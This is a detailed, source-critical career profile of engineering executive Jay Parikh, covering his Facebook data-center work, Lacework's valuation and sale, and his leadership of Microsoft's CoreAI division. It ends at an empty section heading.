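# Jay Parikh: career from Akamai and Facebook to Lacework and Microsoft CoreAI

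## Akamai, Ning and Facebook to 2020: the engineering record

Jay Parikh is an engineering executive who has spent most of his career on the infrastructure behind large internet services. He worked at Akamai from 1999 to 2007 and at Ning from 2007 to 2009, according to Zonebourse's financial-data profile, *Jay Parikh*. He joined Facebook in November 2009 and announced in January 2020 that he was leaving. He helped lead the cloud-security firm Lacework from 2021 and later ran it until its sale in 2024. He joined Microsoft that year and has run CoreAI, the division that builds the company's AI developer platform and tools, since January 2025.

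Most of Parikh's work before 2020 concerned infrastructure: the data centers, servers, networks and underlying software that an online service runs on. A data center is a building that houses servers and supplies them with power and cooling. Opening Facebook on a phone sets off requests to tens or hundreds of software systems on those servers.

### Akamai and Ning

Akamai's business was its content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies of web content close to users. When a reader in Singapore opens an American newspaper, a nearby server fetches each picture across the Pacific once, keeps a copy and sends that copy to later readers. Pages load faster, and the newspaper's own servers handle less traffic. The difficult parts are choosing which server should answer each reader and replacing copies before they go stale.

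Parikh came to Akamai from NetGravity, an early internet advertising company, and rose to vice president of engineering. His speaker biography for a software conference, QCon's *Jay Parikh, Senior Vice President, Ning Inc*, credits him with leading the teams behind many of Akamai's delivery products. It also lists nine years there, slightly longer than the dates above allow. He then oversaw product development, engineering and operations at Ning, which let people set up their own social networks and ran nearly 500,000 of them at the time. Speakers supply such biographies themselves, so this account is better evidence of his posts than of his achievements. His work at Facebook is much better documented.

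### From rented space to Prineville

Facebook's early infrastructure was improvised. According to *Meet Facebook's former cloud fixer* (Helft, 2012), the servers in its small rented cages were overheating in late 2006, and employees bought up fans from drugstores around Silicon Valley. Jonathan Heiliger arrived a few months later to run technical operations and make the infrastructure more stable.

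When Parikh joined, Facebook was still buying off-the-shelf servers and renting data-center space, according to the farewell post quoted in *Facebook VP Of Engineering Jay Parikh Stepping Down* (Chowdhry, 2020). All the engineers fitted on one floor. A team that started with three people was already working in the basement of the Palo Alto headquarters, designing Facebook's first data center. Heiliger dated the start of that work to about two years before April 2011, some months before Parikh arrived.

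Parikh was director of engineering in May 2011, when Heiliger announced that he was leaving and handed Parikh the infrastructure job, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Data Center Exec Heiliger to Leave Facebook*. By 2015 Parikh was vice president of engineering, and by early 2016 he was signing posts as global head of engineering and infrastructure. He reported to Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, as the Bloomberg journalist Kurt Wagner noted in 2020. Some press reports have wrongly given Parikh Schroepfer's title.

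The job covered software as well as buildings. In Xconomy's *Facebook's Parikh* (2012), he explained how his teams had built Timeline, the redesign that put a user's whole history on one page. A page might need hundreds of items from many years, and fetching them one at a time would have taken so long that people would have given up. The engineers fetched items in parallel, computed and cached sections of the page in advance, and combined them on request. Timeline took about six months to build, and Parikh estimated that ordinary methods would have taken two to three times as long. Product teams had started work on top of unfinished back-end systems, which other engineers then repaired and optimized.

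Parikh's current biography at GitHub says that his teams supported Facebook's growth from 300 million people to more than 3 billion. His farewell post described growth from "a few hundred million" to "almost 3 billion" across all the company's apps, while KBI.Media's profile, *Jay Parikh*, gives a figure of 3.5 billion or more. The post is the most reliable of the three, since he wrote it at the time for colleagues who knew the numbers. It differs only slightly from the GitHub biography. The 3.5 billion figure seems to include growth after he left.

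### What the Prineville figures measure

Facebook's data center in Prineville, Oregon, opened in April 2011, and the company published its designs and efficiency figures. Heiliger wrote in Facebook's *Building Efficient Data Centers with the Open Compute Project* (2011) that the data center used 38% less energy than existing facilities to do the same work and cost 24% less. The engineers distributed electricity at 480 volts to cut losses, left out the central backup-power system, and removed every server part that didn't contribute to efficiency, including paint and logos.

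He also reported Prineville's power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a data center draws divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. The ideal PUE is 1.0. Prineville's was 1.07, compared with an average of 1.5 for Facebook's other sites.

These numbers are reasonably consistent. Going from 1.5 to 1.07 cuts the energy needed to run the same computers by about 29%. To reach 38%, the servers themselves would have to do the same work on roughly 13% less power, which is plausible for such stripped-down machines. The press release, Facebook (2011), also described the gain as a "38 percent increase in energy efficiency". That is a different quantity and understates the result, because doing the same work with 38% less energy means doing about 61% more work per unit of energy.

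Measurements during operation supported the PUE figure. The Open Compute Project's *More Effective Computing* reported 1.07 and 1.08 for the first two quarters of 2011, and its later *Learning Lessons at the Prineville Data Center* gave a range of 1.06 to 1.1 through September. These are Facebook's own measurements, but they were taken continuously and published alongside a list of operating problems.

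The 38% and the 24% deserve more caution, because of what Facebook was comparing. The baseline was its leased facilities, as Hansen, in *Facebook's Open Compute Project*, pointed out, and a company that designs a building around its own servers ought to beat a rented one. The cost figure also has a rival. Park, in *Designing a Very Efficient Data Center*, put the reduction in capital expenses at 45%, so the two cannot be measuring the same thing. (Jay Park, who ran data-center design at Facebook, is not Jay Parikh, and it was Park who signed the account of Prineville's design.)

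### Why give the designs away

On the day it announced those results, Facebook launched the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-center and server designs for anyone to use. The first release included specifications and mechanical drawings for motherboards, power supplies, racks, battery cabinets and the building's electrical system. A bank, for example, can order servers built to a published specification from a manufacturer. Dell and Synnex signed up as suppliers at the start. Members can also improve designs and contribute their own. By 2015 nearly 200 companies were taking part.

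Sharing the designs was partly generous, but Facebook gave up very little. It earned its money from advertising, so a rival with cheaper servers took no customers from it. If other large buyers adopted the same designs, manufacturers could make them in greater volume and compete for the orders, and outside engineers would find faults for free. Heiliger gave that last reason himself, saying the community would make advances that Facebook would miss if it kept the work secret. Parikh's reason was about suppliers. Facebook had depended on proprietary hardware that was "inflexible and expensive", as IP Carrier (2016) quoted him, and the companies that sold it stood to lose from the shared designs.

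Publishing the designs also had a public benefit. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey argued in *The importance of Facebook releasing technical details on their data center designs* (2011) that the widest efficiency gap was between the big internet companies and the in-house data centers of ordinary businesses. Those businesses therefore had the most to learn from a published design.

Parikh took over this work within weeks of the launch, and under him it spread from servers to network equipment. Facebook designed the hardware and had generic manufacturers build it. In 2015 he presented a new server called Yosemite and software for Wedge, the company's own network switch. In 2016 came Backpack, a larger switch equivalent to twelve Wedge 100s, which Facebook tested at its data center in Altoona, Iowa (Fortune, 2016). According to Hazelwood's *Facebook Data Centers and the Open Compute Project*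 (2016), the company had seven data centers by that November and had released most of its major designs through the project. Parikh's teams also worked on subsea cables.

Facebook's claimed savings are harder to check than the PUE. In early 2014 Parikh said that infrastructure and a focus on efficiency had saved over $1.2 billion in three years (SiliconANGLE, 2014). A year later, Facebook's *Open Compute Project Summit* (2015) put three years' savings at nearly $2 billion, "thanks to OCP and related efficiency work". Parikh put them at more than $2 billion and, according to CIO's *Facebook nets billions in savings from Open Compute Project*, attributed them to improvements in data centers, software and networks together.

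The headline attributed the whole sum to Open Compute, which is more than Parikh had said. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Any such figure also depends on an estimate of what Facebook would otherwise have spent, which only Facebook could make. It seems safe to say that Facebook saved a great deal of money, but how much of the saving came from open hardware is unknown.

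In February 2016 Parikh tried the same approach on telephone networks. He argued in *Introducing the Telecom Infra Project* (Parikh, 2016) that traditional networks were not scaling fast enough for video and virtual reality. Facebook, Intel, Nokia and several operators, including Deutsche Telekom and SK Telecom, would develop modular equipment in the open. Higginbotham (2016) wrote in *Facebook's Huge Plan to Shake Up Dull World of Telecoms* that the likely losers were established suppliers such as Ericsson and Cisco. The group had 300 members by October, although membership is weak evidence that anyone's network improved.

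### The storm drills

The best-documented piece of engineering from Parikh's time at Facebook is a program of deliberately caused failures. When Hurricane Sandy struck the American East Coast in October 2012, Facebook ran on three major data centers. The storm came within 30 miles of the one in Ashburn, Virginia, and within a few hundred miles of the one in Forest City, North Carolina, which held the primary copies of all its main databases. Meta (2023), as the company is now called, later wrote that losing either would have been devastating. Neither failed, but Facebook set up a team, Project Storm, to find out what would have happened if one had.

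Parikh first described the result in September 2014. In Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014), he says "we turned the entire region off" for a day, shutting down tens of megawatts. A region is a cluster of data-center buildings on one site. He says the shutdown was "actually pretty boring for us".

Both parts of that account need correction. Meta's engineers wrote in 2023 that the early storms had isolated a region from the rest of the network, and that the company had never shut down a working production region before the winter of 2022. SiliconANGLE's *Meet Project Storm, Facebook's SWAT team for disaster-proofing data centers* (2016) had reported that the preparatory drills left the electricity on, since cutting it could damage servers permanently. The drill therefore stopped the region from serving users while its machines stayed powered.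 This severely tested whether the other regions could cope, but not whether the disconnected region could restart after losing power.

In a 2016 keynote, Parikh said "all hell broke loose" during Facebook's early drills, according to AIwire's *Facebook and Natural Disasters* (2016). He showed a graph of traffic swinging wildly between systems. He said an engineer who sees such a graph has bad data, a broken control system, or no idea what he is doing, and the data turned out to be fine.

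The clearest explanation for the chaos is in a 2018 conference paper, *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, the engineers who built the replacement control system. *Maelstrom* explains that ordinary web traffic is simple to move. A user's request first reaches a small Facebook site nearby, which forwards it to a data center according to adjustable weights. Engineers can "drain" a data center by setting its weight to zero, which sends its requests elsewhere.

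Other traffic is harder to move. A messaging session is tied to one machine, so operators have to send new sessions elsewhere and then break the old ones, which forces people's apps to reconnect. If a database's primary copy is in the failing region, a secondary copy elsewhere has to catch up and take over. The order of the steps also matters. If operators cut off the messages that tell a cache its contents are out of date before moving the readers who use that cache, those readers will see old data. Moving all the traffic at once can also overload the healthy data centers.

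The Maelstrom system stores these dependencies as a graph of tasks. It runs independent tasks in parallel, moves traffic in steps, monitors each service, and slows down if a service's health declines. Engineers discovered many of the dependencies only when they caused problems. In one test, operators restored web traffic after 55 minutes, while a back-end service it needed was still drained. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and stopped only when someone restored the service at minute 375. The dependency was then added to the runbook, the list of steps for taking a data center down and bringing it back.

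The first drain tests covered only web servers, took more than ten hours and were repeatedly interrupted. By 2018 Facebook could move all user-facing traffic out of any data center in under 40 minutes. It ran several drain tests a week and, every quarter, a full storm test that also cut the region off from the network. Over four years the same system had handled more than 100 real outages. In one, fiber cuts removed over 85% of the backbone capacity to a data center, and operators drained it in about an hour and a half. These figures come from a paper by Facebook's own engineers, but unlike a keynote, it is detailed enough for specialists to scrutinize.

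Parikh did not co-write the paper. By his own account, his role was to make sure the company went through with the shutdown drills. Another senior executive did not believe the first big drill would happen, but Parikh refused to back down. He also refused to postpone drills for product launches, since nobody knew how a launch would behave during an outage and "there's only one way to find out", as he is quoted in *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers* (Sverdlik, 2016). Teams timed themselves on every task. Restoring a region proved much harder than emptying it, and Parikh compared the job to reassembling an aircraft carrier.

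The program continued after he left and eventually did what he had described in 2014. In the winter of 2022, when European electricity supplies looked uncertain, Meta began shutting regions down completely and restarting them. On the first attempt, the software managing the shutdown responded to its own shutdown signal and switched off too early. By 2026, engineers were cutting power to large production regions without any preparatory steps, according to Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026).

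### Aquila

Parikh also ran Facebook's attempt to use solar-powered drones to deliver internet access to some of the 1.6 billion people who lived outside mobile broadband coverage. In *Aquila's first flight* (2016), Parikh described a drone with the wingspan of an airliner that would circle above 60,000 feet for up to three months, serving an area 60 miles across by laser and high-frequency radio.

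The post, dated 21 July 2016, announced the first full-scale flight. It called the flight "so successful" that the team kept the aircraft up for more than 90 minutes, three times as long as planned. It did not mention that a wing had broken before landing.

The *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, gives the full sequence. The flight was near Yuma, Arizona, on 28 June. With about 40 minutes to go, the crew noticed that the wind had passed the test limit of 7 knots. On the final approach, a gust lifted the drone above its intended path. The autopilot lowered the nose to correct this, and the airspeed rose from 24 knots to 28 because the aircraft had too little drag to descend steeply without speeding up. The autopilot then raised the control surfaces on the wings, which at that speed put more load on the outer wing than the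 structure could take. The right wing failed 20 feet above the ground. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was substantially damaged.

In *Reviewing Aquila's first full-scale test flight*, Facebook said it had stayed silent because the investigation's rules prevented it from sharing details. That is a fair reason for not discussing the cause, but it does not explain why Parikh's post left out the failure itself. The company's longer engineering post, *Flying Aquila*, mentioned "a structural failure we experienced just before landing" in half a sentence near the end of its test results. Parikh's post warned that failures were to be expected, but readers would still have come away thinking that this flight had not had one.

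The engineers planned an airbrake and programmed the autopilot to prioritize airspeed over accuracy. A second flight, on 22 May 2017, lasted an hour and 46 minutes and ended in a good landing, according to Facebook's *Aquila's successful second flight*. In June 2018 Facebook stopped building aircraft and closed the site in Bridgwater, England, where it had worked on them. According to AFP's *Facebook halts production of drones for internet delivery* (2018), Facebook said that aerospace companies were now investing in the technology and that it would work with partners such as Airbus instead.

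That reason may well be true, but the program was also far from its target of ninety days aloft, which is more than a thousand times as long as the second flight. Batteries would have made up about half of the aircraft's mass, and the fleet had to be cheaper than cables and towers. Servers were easier for Facebook to develop because it was its own customer, could try a design in one building before ordering more, and needed nobody's permission to change it. The drones depended on battery chemistry, aviation rules, radio spectrum and the cooperation of telephone companies, and Facebook's skill with data centers helped with none of these.

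### Leaving Facebook

Parikh announced in a post on 28 January 2020 that he was leaving Facebook, with no new job lined up. Business Insider's *Facebook's Jay Parikh, the veteran datacenter exec who helped the company cope* (2020) called him "largely responsible" for helping Facebook build and maintain its infrastructure. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, commented on the post that much of the company's progress "just wouldn't have been possible without you".

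Farewell praise is weaker evidence than the published designs, the PUE readings and the Maelstrom paper, which outsiders could inspect. These show that the organization Parikh ran did first-rate work, but they do not separate his share from that of the thousands of people he managed. Heiliger's team built Prineville and launched Open Compute before Parikh had the job, and other engineers designed the systems that made the drills work. Parikh thanked the infrastructure team in his post, and he had said in 2016 that "there isn't one person at Facebook who understands how the whole system works". His visible contribution was deciding to keep funding open hardware, to hold the drills on schedule, and to back Aquila for as long as he did.

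He stayed for a few months to hand over his duties. Zonebourse's profile lists him at the company until 2021, which is hard to reconcile with a handover of a few months. David Mortenson, a vice president of engineering who had joined in 2011, took over infrastructure, and Facebook was expected to divide the rest of the job among several executives.

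## Lacework, 2021 to 2024: the financial record

In May 2021, sixteen months after announcing he would leave Facebook, Parikh became an adviser to Lacework, a cloud-security company in San Jose, California. He has also sat on the board of the software company Atlassian, according to SecurityInformed's profile of him, which gives no dates.

Lacework made Parikh co-chief executive and a director on 27 July 2021. His co-chief executive, David Hatfield, was a friend from Akamai who had run Lacework since February and had recruited him. Parikh took charge of product, engineering and infrastructure, while Hatfield kept strategy, expansion and operations, according to Lacework's press release (2021). Hatfield stepped down in October 2022 (Contrary Research, 2023), and Parikh, the company's fifth chief executive since 2017, then ran it alone until the summer of 2024.

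### What Lacework sold

Sanjay Kalra and Vikram Kapoor founded Lacework in 2015. It sold a cloud security platform, software that monitors a company's rented computing systems for weaknesses and attacks. A retailer that rents servers from Amazon, for example, relies on Amazon to protect the buildings and machines but has to protect its own programs, passwords and settings. One employee who leaves a storage folder open to the public can expose every customer's records.

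Security teams traditionally wrote rules for this, such as an alert whenever someone enters ten wrong passwords in a row. Rules need constant upkeep, set off false alarms, and miss attacks that nobody anticipated. Lacework's system, Polygraph, collected activity logs from the cloud provider and data from the running machines. It learned which users, programs and machines normally interacted, and flagged departures from that pattern. If a database server that had only exchanged data with the retailer's website began sending files to an unfamiliar address, Polygraph would raise an alert. Contrary Research gives an example in which the system reduced 243 million data points to one alert. Unusual activity is often innocent, so the system's usefulness depended on how well it could distinguish harmless activity from attacks.

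To monitor activity inside running machines, Lacework needed customers to install a small program on each one. Jonathan Jaffe, head of security at the insurer Lemonade, had used Lacework at a previous company. He said engineers disliked installing and maintaining such programs and feared they would slow systems down, and that machines without one left gaps in what he could see. He made these comments in a case study for Orca, a competitor, so he was hardly neutral, but the complaint is specific and recurs in the story of Lacework's decline.

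### The $8.3 billion valuation

Lacework raised $525 million in January 2021 at a valuation of $1 billion, before Parikh had any role there. On 18 November, less than four months after he became co-chief executive, it raised another $1.3 billion at a valuation of $8.3 billion, according to *Cloud security startup Lacework valued at $8.3 bln after mammoth funding round* (Saini and Nishant, 2021). Hatfield told Saini and Nishant that the company was considering a stock-market listing. In its funding announcement (2021), Lacework called the round the largest in the security industry's history. Sutter Hill Ventures, which had incubated Lacework, was among the lead investors.

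"We are experiencing tremendous growth with no signs of slowing down," Parikh said in VentureBeat's *Lacework lands $1.3B to expand its cloud cybersecurity platform*. Revenue was growing from a small base. Lacework said it had more than tripled in a year. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *Lacework* that annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions in force) was $20 million in 2020 and about $60 million at the end of 2021. By those estimates, investors paid about 138 times recurring revenue.

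Contrary Research's much higher figure of $102 million in revenue for 2021 is hard to believe. If revenue tripled to reach that figure, it would have been about $34 million in 2020, well above Sacra's estimate. The figure would also mean that Lacework barely grew or even shrank over the next three years, since most estimates for 2024 are $100 million or less.

Lacework's staff grew even faster than its revenue. It had about 200 employees at the start of 2021 and more than 1,000 by March 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity startup Lacework lays off 20% of workforce* (2022). On 25 May 2022, it laid off about a fifth of them, which was probably around 200 people according to CRN's *Lacework Lays Off 20 Percent Of Staff Six Months After Raising $1.3B*.

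Hatfield and Parikh blamed a "seismic shift" in public and private markets. They said they had changed the company's plan so that its cash would last until it became profitable. Lacework had raised $1.3 billion six months earlier and was in no immediate danger of running out. But it had presumably planned its hiring on the assumption that investors or a stock-market listing would keep funding its losses, and by May 2022 that assumption no longer looked safe.

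### Wiz, Fortinet and the price

In the spring of 2024 Lacework signed a letter of intent to sell itself to Wiz, its most successful young competitor. The price was $150 million to $200 million, and Lacework's investors would also divide its remaining $800 million in cash, according to Calcalist's *Cyber decacorn Wiz in advanced negotiation to acquire Lacework for $150-200 million*. Wiz had recently paid about $350 million for Gem Security, a startup founded in 2022. The Lacework deal fell through while Wiz was examining the company's books and operations, according to Calcalist's *Wiz deal to acquire Lacework collapses*.

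Fortinet, a security company best known for its firewalls, announced on 10 June 2024 that it would buy Lacework, but did not disclose the price. Forrester's *Fortinet Acquires Lacework* estimated the price at $200 million to $230 million, assuming Fortinet had paid 20 to 30% more than Wiz's rumored offer. News reports repeated that range for months.

That figure was too high. Fortinet paid $152.3 million in cash and closed the deal on 1 August 2024, according to its annual filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for that year. The filing called the accounting for the purchase preliminary, but Fortinet (2025), a quarterly report from more than a year after the deal, gave the same price and breakdown. Fortinet therefore paid about the least that Wiz had reportedly been willing to pay.

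Lacework's price fell 98.2%, from a valuation of $8.3 billion to a purchase price of $152.3 million, but the two figures include very different amounts of cash. Globes' *Wiz signs letter of intent to buy Lacework* noted that the $8.3 billion was a post-money valuation, so it included the $1.3 billion investors had just put in. Fortinet received only $6.2 million of cash with the company.

Lacework is very unlikely to have lost nearly $800 million in the few months after the Wiz talks, so its investors probably took the cash out first, as they would have done under the Wiz deal. If they did, they got back around $950 million in all, about half of the $1.85 billion or more that Lacework had raised, and their holdings fell by about 89% from the peak. They lost money either way, which is consistent with Forrester's remark that the venture capitalists were unlikely to see any return. The business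 itself, excluding its cash, lost about 98% of its value.

In its accounts, Fortinet valued Lacework's technology at $39.5 million and its customer relationships at $7.5 million. The largest item was $244.4 million of deferred tax assets, mostly the right to set Lacework's past losses against future taxable profits. At the 21% federal tax rate, that corresponds to roughly $1.2 billion of losses. Lacework had raised nearly $1.9 billion and reportedly had $800 million left, a difference of about $1.1 billion, which is reasonably consistent with that estimate.

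Because of the tax assets, Fortinet booked a $106.3 million gain on a "bargain purchase", meaning the net assets it acquired were worth more on paper than it paid. The bargain was probably smaller in practice, because accounting rules don't adjust for how long a company must wait to use such losses, and US tax law limits how quickly a buyer can use them.

Between 2 August and the end of the year, Lacework had $31.1 million in revenue and lost $45.8 million. That is about $75 million a year in revenue, within Forrester's estimate of $70 million to $90 million for recurring revenue and below the $100 million in Calcalist's reports. Parikh had already left by then, and the figures may reflect customers lost and costs incurred because of the sale. Even so, Lacework lost about $1.50 for every dollar of revenue and was not close to profitability, the aim of its 2022 layoffs.

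### Why the value fell

Hatfield and Parikh's explanation in 2022, that the market had turned, is partly right. Forrester's *The Reaper Comes For Cyber Unicorns* reported that Cybereason and OneTrust, two other well-funded security companies, also cut staff that year, by 10% and 25% respectively. Cheap capital had disappeared faster than any of them expected. By December 2022, customers were delaying security purchases and splitting them into smaller ones, according to SiliconANGLE (2022).

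Investors were still backing cloud security despite Lacework's problems. Wiz, in the same market, raised $1 billion in May 2024 at a valuation of $12 billion, with over $350 million of recurring revenue, according to Forrester's *Cloud Security Provider Wiz Raises $1B In VC Funding*. Google later agreed to buy Wiz for $32 billion, S&P Global reported.

The Wiz figures give a rough estimate of how much of the fall in Lacework's value was due to the market. Wiz's investors paid about 34 times recurring revenue, a quarter of Lacework's 2021 multiple. At 34 times, Lacework would have been worth about $2.1 billion in November 2021, so around three-quarters of its peak value would have gone even if investors had thought as highly of it as they did of Wiz. The further 93% fall, from $2.1 billion to $152 million, was due to Lacework's own slow growth, heavy losses and weak position against its competitors.

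Wiz, founded in 2020, was the most obvious of these. It connected to a customer's cloud accounts and scanned them without installing anything on individual machines. Such scans can miss an attack in progress that an installed program would catch, but a customer could quickly cover everything it owned with little objection from its engineers. Wiz also sold to much larger companies, including over 40% of the Fortune 100, while Lacework's average deal was about $150,000 at the end of 2021.

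Lacework added scanning that didn't require installed programs and a tool for finding excessive access rights. In 2024 Forrester judged that both of these, and Lacework's checks for unsafe settings, were behind those of many competitors. Parikh was responsible for products from his first day as co-chief executive, so this criticism applies to him more directly than any other. In his defense, Lacework had chosen its basic design long before he arrived, and Wiz was already on the market.

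Press accounts also mentioned a shift by customers toward large suppliers that sell many security products together. Weinberg and Holmes cited this as background to the talks in *Security Startup Wiz in Talks to Acquire Lacework for $200 Million*. The shift surely made business harder for Lacework, though Wiz, also a young specialist, thrived.

Responsibility for the spending is harder to assign. The hiring spree began before Parikh arrived, and Hatfield ran operations. But Parikh was a director and co-chief executive when Lacework raised the $1.3 billion, and he said publicly that the company would use the money to expand its workforce. Holmes and Mascarenhas, in *How Lacework Went From Cybersecurity Stardom to Fire Sale Talks*, blamed "reckless spending, stagnant sales and management dysfunction". The cash figures support the charge about spending. If Calcalist was right about the $800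 million, Lacework had used up at least $500 million since the November 2021 round, or more than $17 million a month, and Parikh was in sole charge for over half of that time.

McLaughlin's *From a CEO Revolving Door to Comparisons With Snowflake* described a period before Parikh joined when Lacework had sluggish sales and changing chief executives, from which it had seemed to recover. The Tech Sales Newsletter's *Lessons from Lacework* argued that the company never had product-market fit or a strong sales organization. "Never" seems too strong for a company that tripled its revenue in a year, but Sacra's estimate of $95 million in revenue for 2023 implies growth of only about 58% over the two years after 2021.

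Lacework's leadership also remained unstable. The chief architect, Úlfar Erlingsson, left for Google in January 2024, and CISO2CISO described "huge C-suite turnover" when the Wiz talks became public. Kevin Kiley, whom Lacework had hired as head of sales in October 2023, told CRN that the company was in "growth mode" and aiming for a stock-market listing. CRN's report of the sale, *Fortinet To Acquire Cloud Security Unicorn Lacework, Bolster SASE Platform*, referred to that recent interview.

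The sale price is therefore a poor measure of Parikh's performance. It reflects what one buyer would pay when the sellers had few alternatives. The 98% fall also depends on the starting valuation, which investors set at 138 times revenue. To judge Parikh from the figures, one would need to know what another chief executive could have done with the company he took over in October 2022. By then it had already cut a fifth of its staff, and funding was no longer easy to raise. Still, he did not turn Lacework around. He had 21 months alone in the job and a large cash reserve, but the company sold for about twice its annual revenue.

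Lacework, which Parikh still ran, told customers in *A new era of security in the cloud* that the sale was a milestone to celebrate "with immense gratitude" and that the company was now "more excited and well-resourced than ever". Forrester called the deal a "fire sale", and Jander, in *Here's How Fortinet Could Benefit from Buying Lacework*, called it a "salvage operation". The analysts' descriptions fit the price much better, although they too thought Fortinet was getting useful technology.

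Parikh's LinkedIn profile gave July 2024 as the end of his time at Lacework, and Fortinet's announcement of the completed purchase did not mention him, according to CRN's *Fortinet Completes Acquisition Of Former Cloud Security Unicorn Lacework*. Later that year he joined Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees in a note that Parikh had "an impressive track record" and cited his experience of building and scaling technical teams.

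## Microsoft from 2024: CoreAI in memos and interviews

Microsoft announced on 31 October 2024 that Parikh was joining its senior leadership team. In a note to employees, Nadella said the company had to keep adding exceptional people, and named security, quality and AI innovation as the priorities. He cited Parikh's experience of scaling teams and connections among startups and venture capitalists. He listed Lacework as Parikh's latest job but did not say how it had ended.

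CRN's *Ex-Lacework CEO Jay Parikh To Join Microsoft In Senior Exec Role* noted that Parikh would report directly to Nadella, but that the announcement gave him no title or responsibilities. Nadella seems to have hired him before settling what his job would be, and promised to say more "in the next few months". Parikh later said in Runtime's *Microsoft's Jay Parikh*, a November 2025 interview, that he spent that time meeting people and learning as much as he could.

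### What CoreAI combined

Seventy-four days later, on 13 January 2025, Nadella (2025) announced in *Introducing CoreAI* a new engineering division, CoreAI – Platform and Tools, with Parikh as its executive vice president. It absorbed the AI Platform group and the developer division, which makes the Visual Studio Code editor and other programming tools. Three more teams came from the office of the chief technology officer: AI Supercomputer, AI Agentic Runtimes and Engineering Thrive. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft forms new AI engineering group led by Jay Parikh* (2025) explained that Engineering Thrive measures and improves the efficiency of Microsoft's own software development.

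Eric Boyd, Jason Taylor, Julia Liuson and Tim Bozarth now reported to Parikh, along with their teams. Boyd ran the AI platform and Taylor was deputy chief technology officer for AI infrastructure, according to American Bazaar. Liuson ran the developer division. Scott Guthrie kept the cloud business, so Parikh, who was known for his work on data centers, was now mainly in charge of software.

The division was to build everything that Microsoft's own product teams and its outside customers need to create and run AI applications and agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to pursue a goal, carrying out a task of several steps with limited supervision. Nadella's plan had three main products:

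- Foundry, Microsoft's cloud service for building and running AI applications and agents.
- GitHub, the Microsoft-owned service where developers store, review and release code.
- GitHub Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, which began by completing lines of code and now also runs agents.

The memo made CoreAI responsible for developing GitHub Copilot, and GitHub later moved into the division. Nadella wanted the assistant and the platform under one leader so that each would improve the other. For example, if the Copilot team finds that its agents lose track of long tasks, the platform team can fix the fault for every customer who builds agents. Parikh also took charge of developer productivity across the company.

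Most of what is public about Parikh's plans for CoreAI comes from memos like this one, company posts and friendly interviews. (Microsoft paid for Runtime's travel and accommodation at the conference where the interview took place.) These sources are good evidence of what Parikh and Nadella intended and prioritized, but poor evidence of results, because the speakers picked the examples and gave few numbers. According to Microsoft's *Accelerating the AI Platform Shift*, Parikh told employees at a staff meeting in early 2025 to keep asking how they were measuring whether they were useful, but the write-up doesn't give any measures.

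### The agent factory

Parikh calls his model of software production the "agent factory". *From Software Factory to Agent Factory*, which the venture capital firm Madrona wrote after interviewing him, describes an assembly line that combines AI models, new research and production systems to produce agents. He used the phrase for Foundry in *Raise Your Level of AI Ambition*, a 2025 interview with Analyse Podcast, so it is partly a sales pitch for that product.

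Parikh's pitch reflects a real change in how software is built. For decades, he says, developers interviewed customers, designed a database, wrote the application's logic and built a user interface. An employee expense system built that way has a table of claims, a rule for every case somebody thought of (such as rejecting hotel bills over $300) and a form. One built Parikh's way has a model at its center that can read the travel policy, look up the claim, request a missing receipt and choose the next step. The developers write fewer rules and spend their effort on giving the model the right information, limiting what it can do and testing how it behaves.

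The comparison with a factory does not hold for inspection. A manufacturer can judge goods from a sample because they are nearly identical, but an agent may treat two similar claims differently, so it needs checking while it runs as well as before release. Parikh seems to accept this, since he says customers should monitor their agents' work for correctness as well as speed and cost.

He also advises companies to train off-the-shelf models further on their own data. He says a single product may need several models, with an expensive closed model where nothing else works and a cheaper open one where it is good enough.

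### What developers do all day

Developers used to spend a lot of their time writing code and only a little on the specification and testing. Parikh says that they are now spending less time on code and more on the other two. The developer describes what the software should do and gathers the context, agents write the code, and the developer checks the result. Prototypes become easier to build, so a team can try several and use what it learns to write better tests.

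Parikh told Analyse Podcast that coding is merging with compilation, the automatic step that turns a finished program into instructions for the machine. This comparison overrates agents. Compilers are so reliable that programmers almost never read their output, but Parikh himself says he has to watch an agent in case it gets stuck or produces something full of problems. Watching it takes up some of the time saved on typing.

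The need to check agents' work also limits how many projects one developer can run in parallel, which is the change that excites Parikh most. If an agent takes two hours to do a task and a developer takes 40 minutes to review the result, the developer can keep three agents busy, and a fourth only adds to the backlog of unreviewed work. Faster checking would raise that limit. Parikh told Runtime that the most advanced teams already use agents to help with verification and deployment while people stay involved. This works to the extent that the checking agents catch the coding agents' mistakes.

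Parikh divides users into those amazed by what AI can do and those frustrated that it can't do more. He tells the first group to delegate harder tasks, and the second to learn more about the tools and try again soon, because a task that fails today may work in a month. This has held up well as advice about a fast-improving technology. It is less useful for deciding whether a given tool is worth buying now, because it makes every failure a reason to keep trying.

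### Eleven weeks into five

Parikh's favorite example is Singapore Airlines. The airline had planned 11 weeks for a major feature in its consumer app, and a team using GitHub Copilot finished it in five. He told Runtime that within about two months the team had also cleared its backlog of features and bugs. He found this more interesting than the faster project, and said he didn't think anyone had cleared a backlog before.

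This is a supplier's anecdote about a customer. The 11 weeks were an estimate, and without a comparison group, nobody knows how long the same team would have taken without Copilot. The original schedule may have had slack, and a team that knows its project is a showcase tends to work hard. Parikh did not say how large the backlog was. He did tell Analyse Podcast that saving so much time is "not very common", but the edited Runtime interview a few weeks later omitted this caveat.

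Controlled evidence from the same year is much less favorable to AI tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the research group METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks. The 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools, though they believed AI had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, and METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speedup, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because so many developers avoided working without AI.

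The airline's result could well be real, but it is weak evidence of what a typical customer should expect. The METR trial is a good reason to distrust developers' impressions of time saved, though the airline could at least measure how long a finished project took.

### Microsoft's own developers

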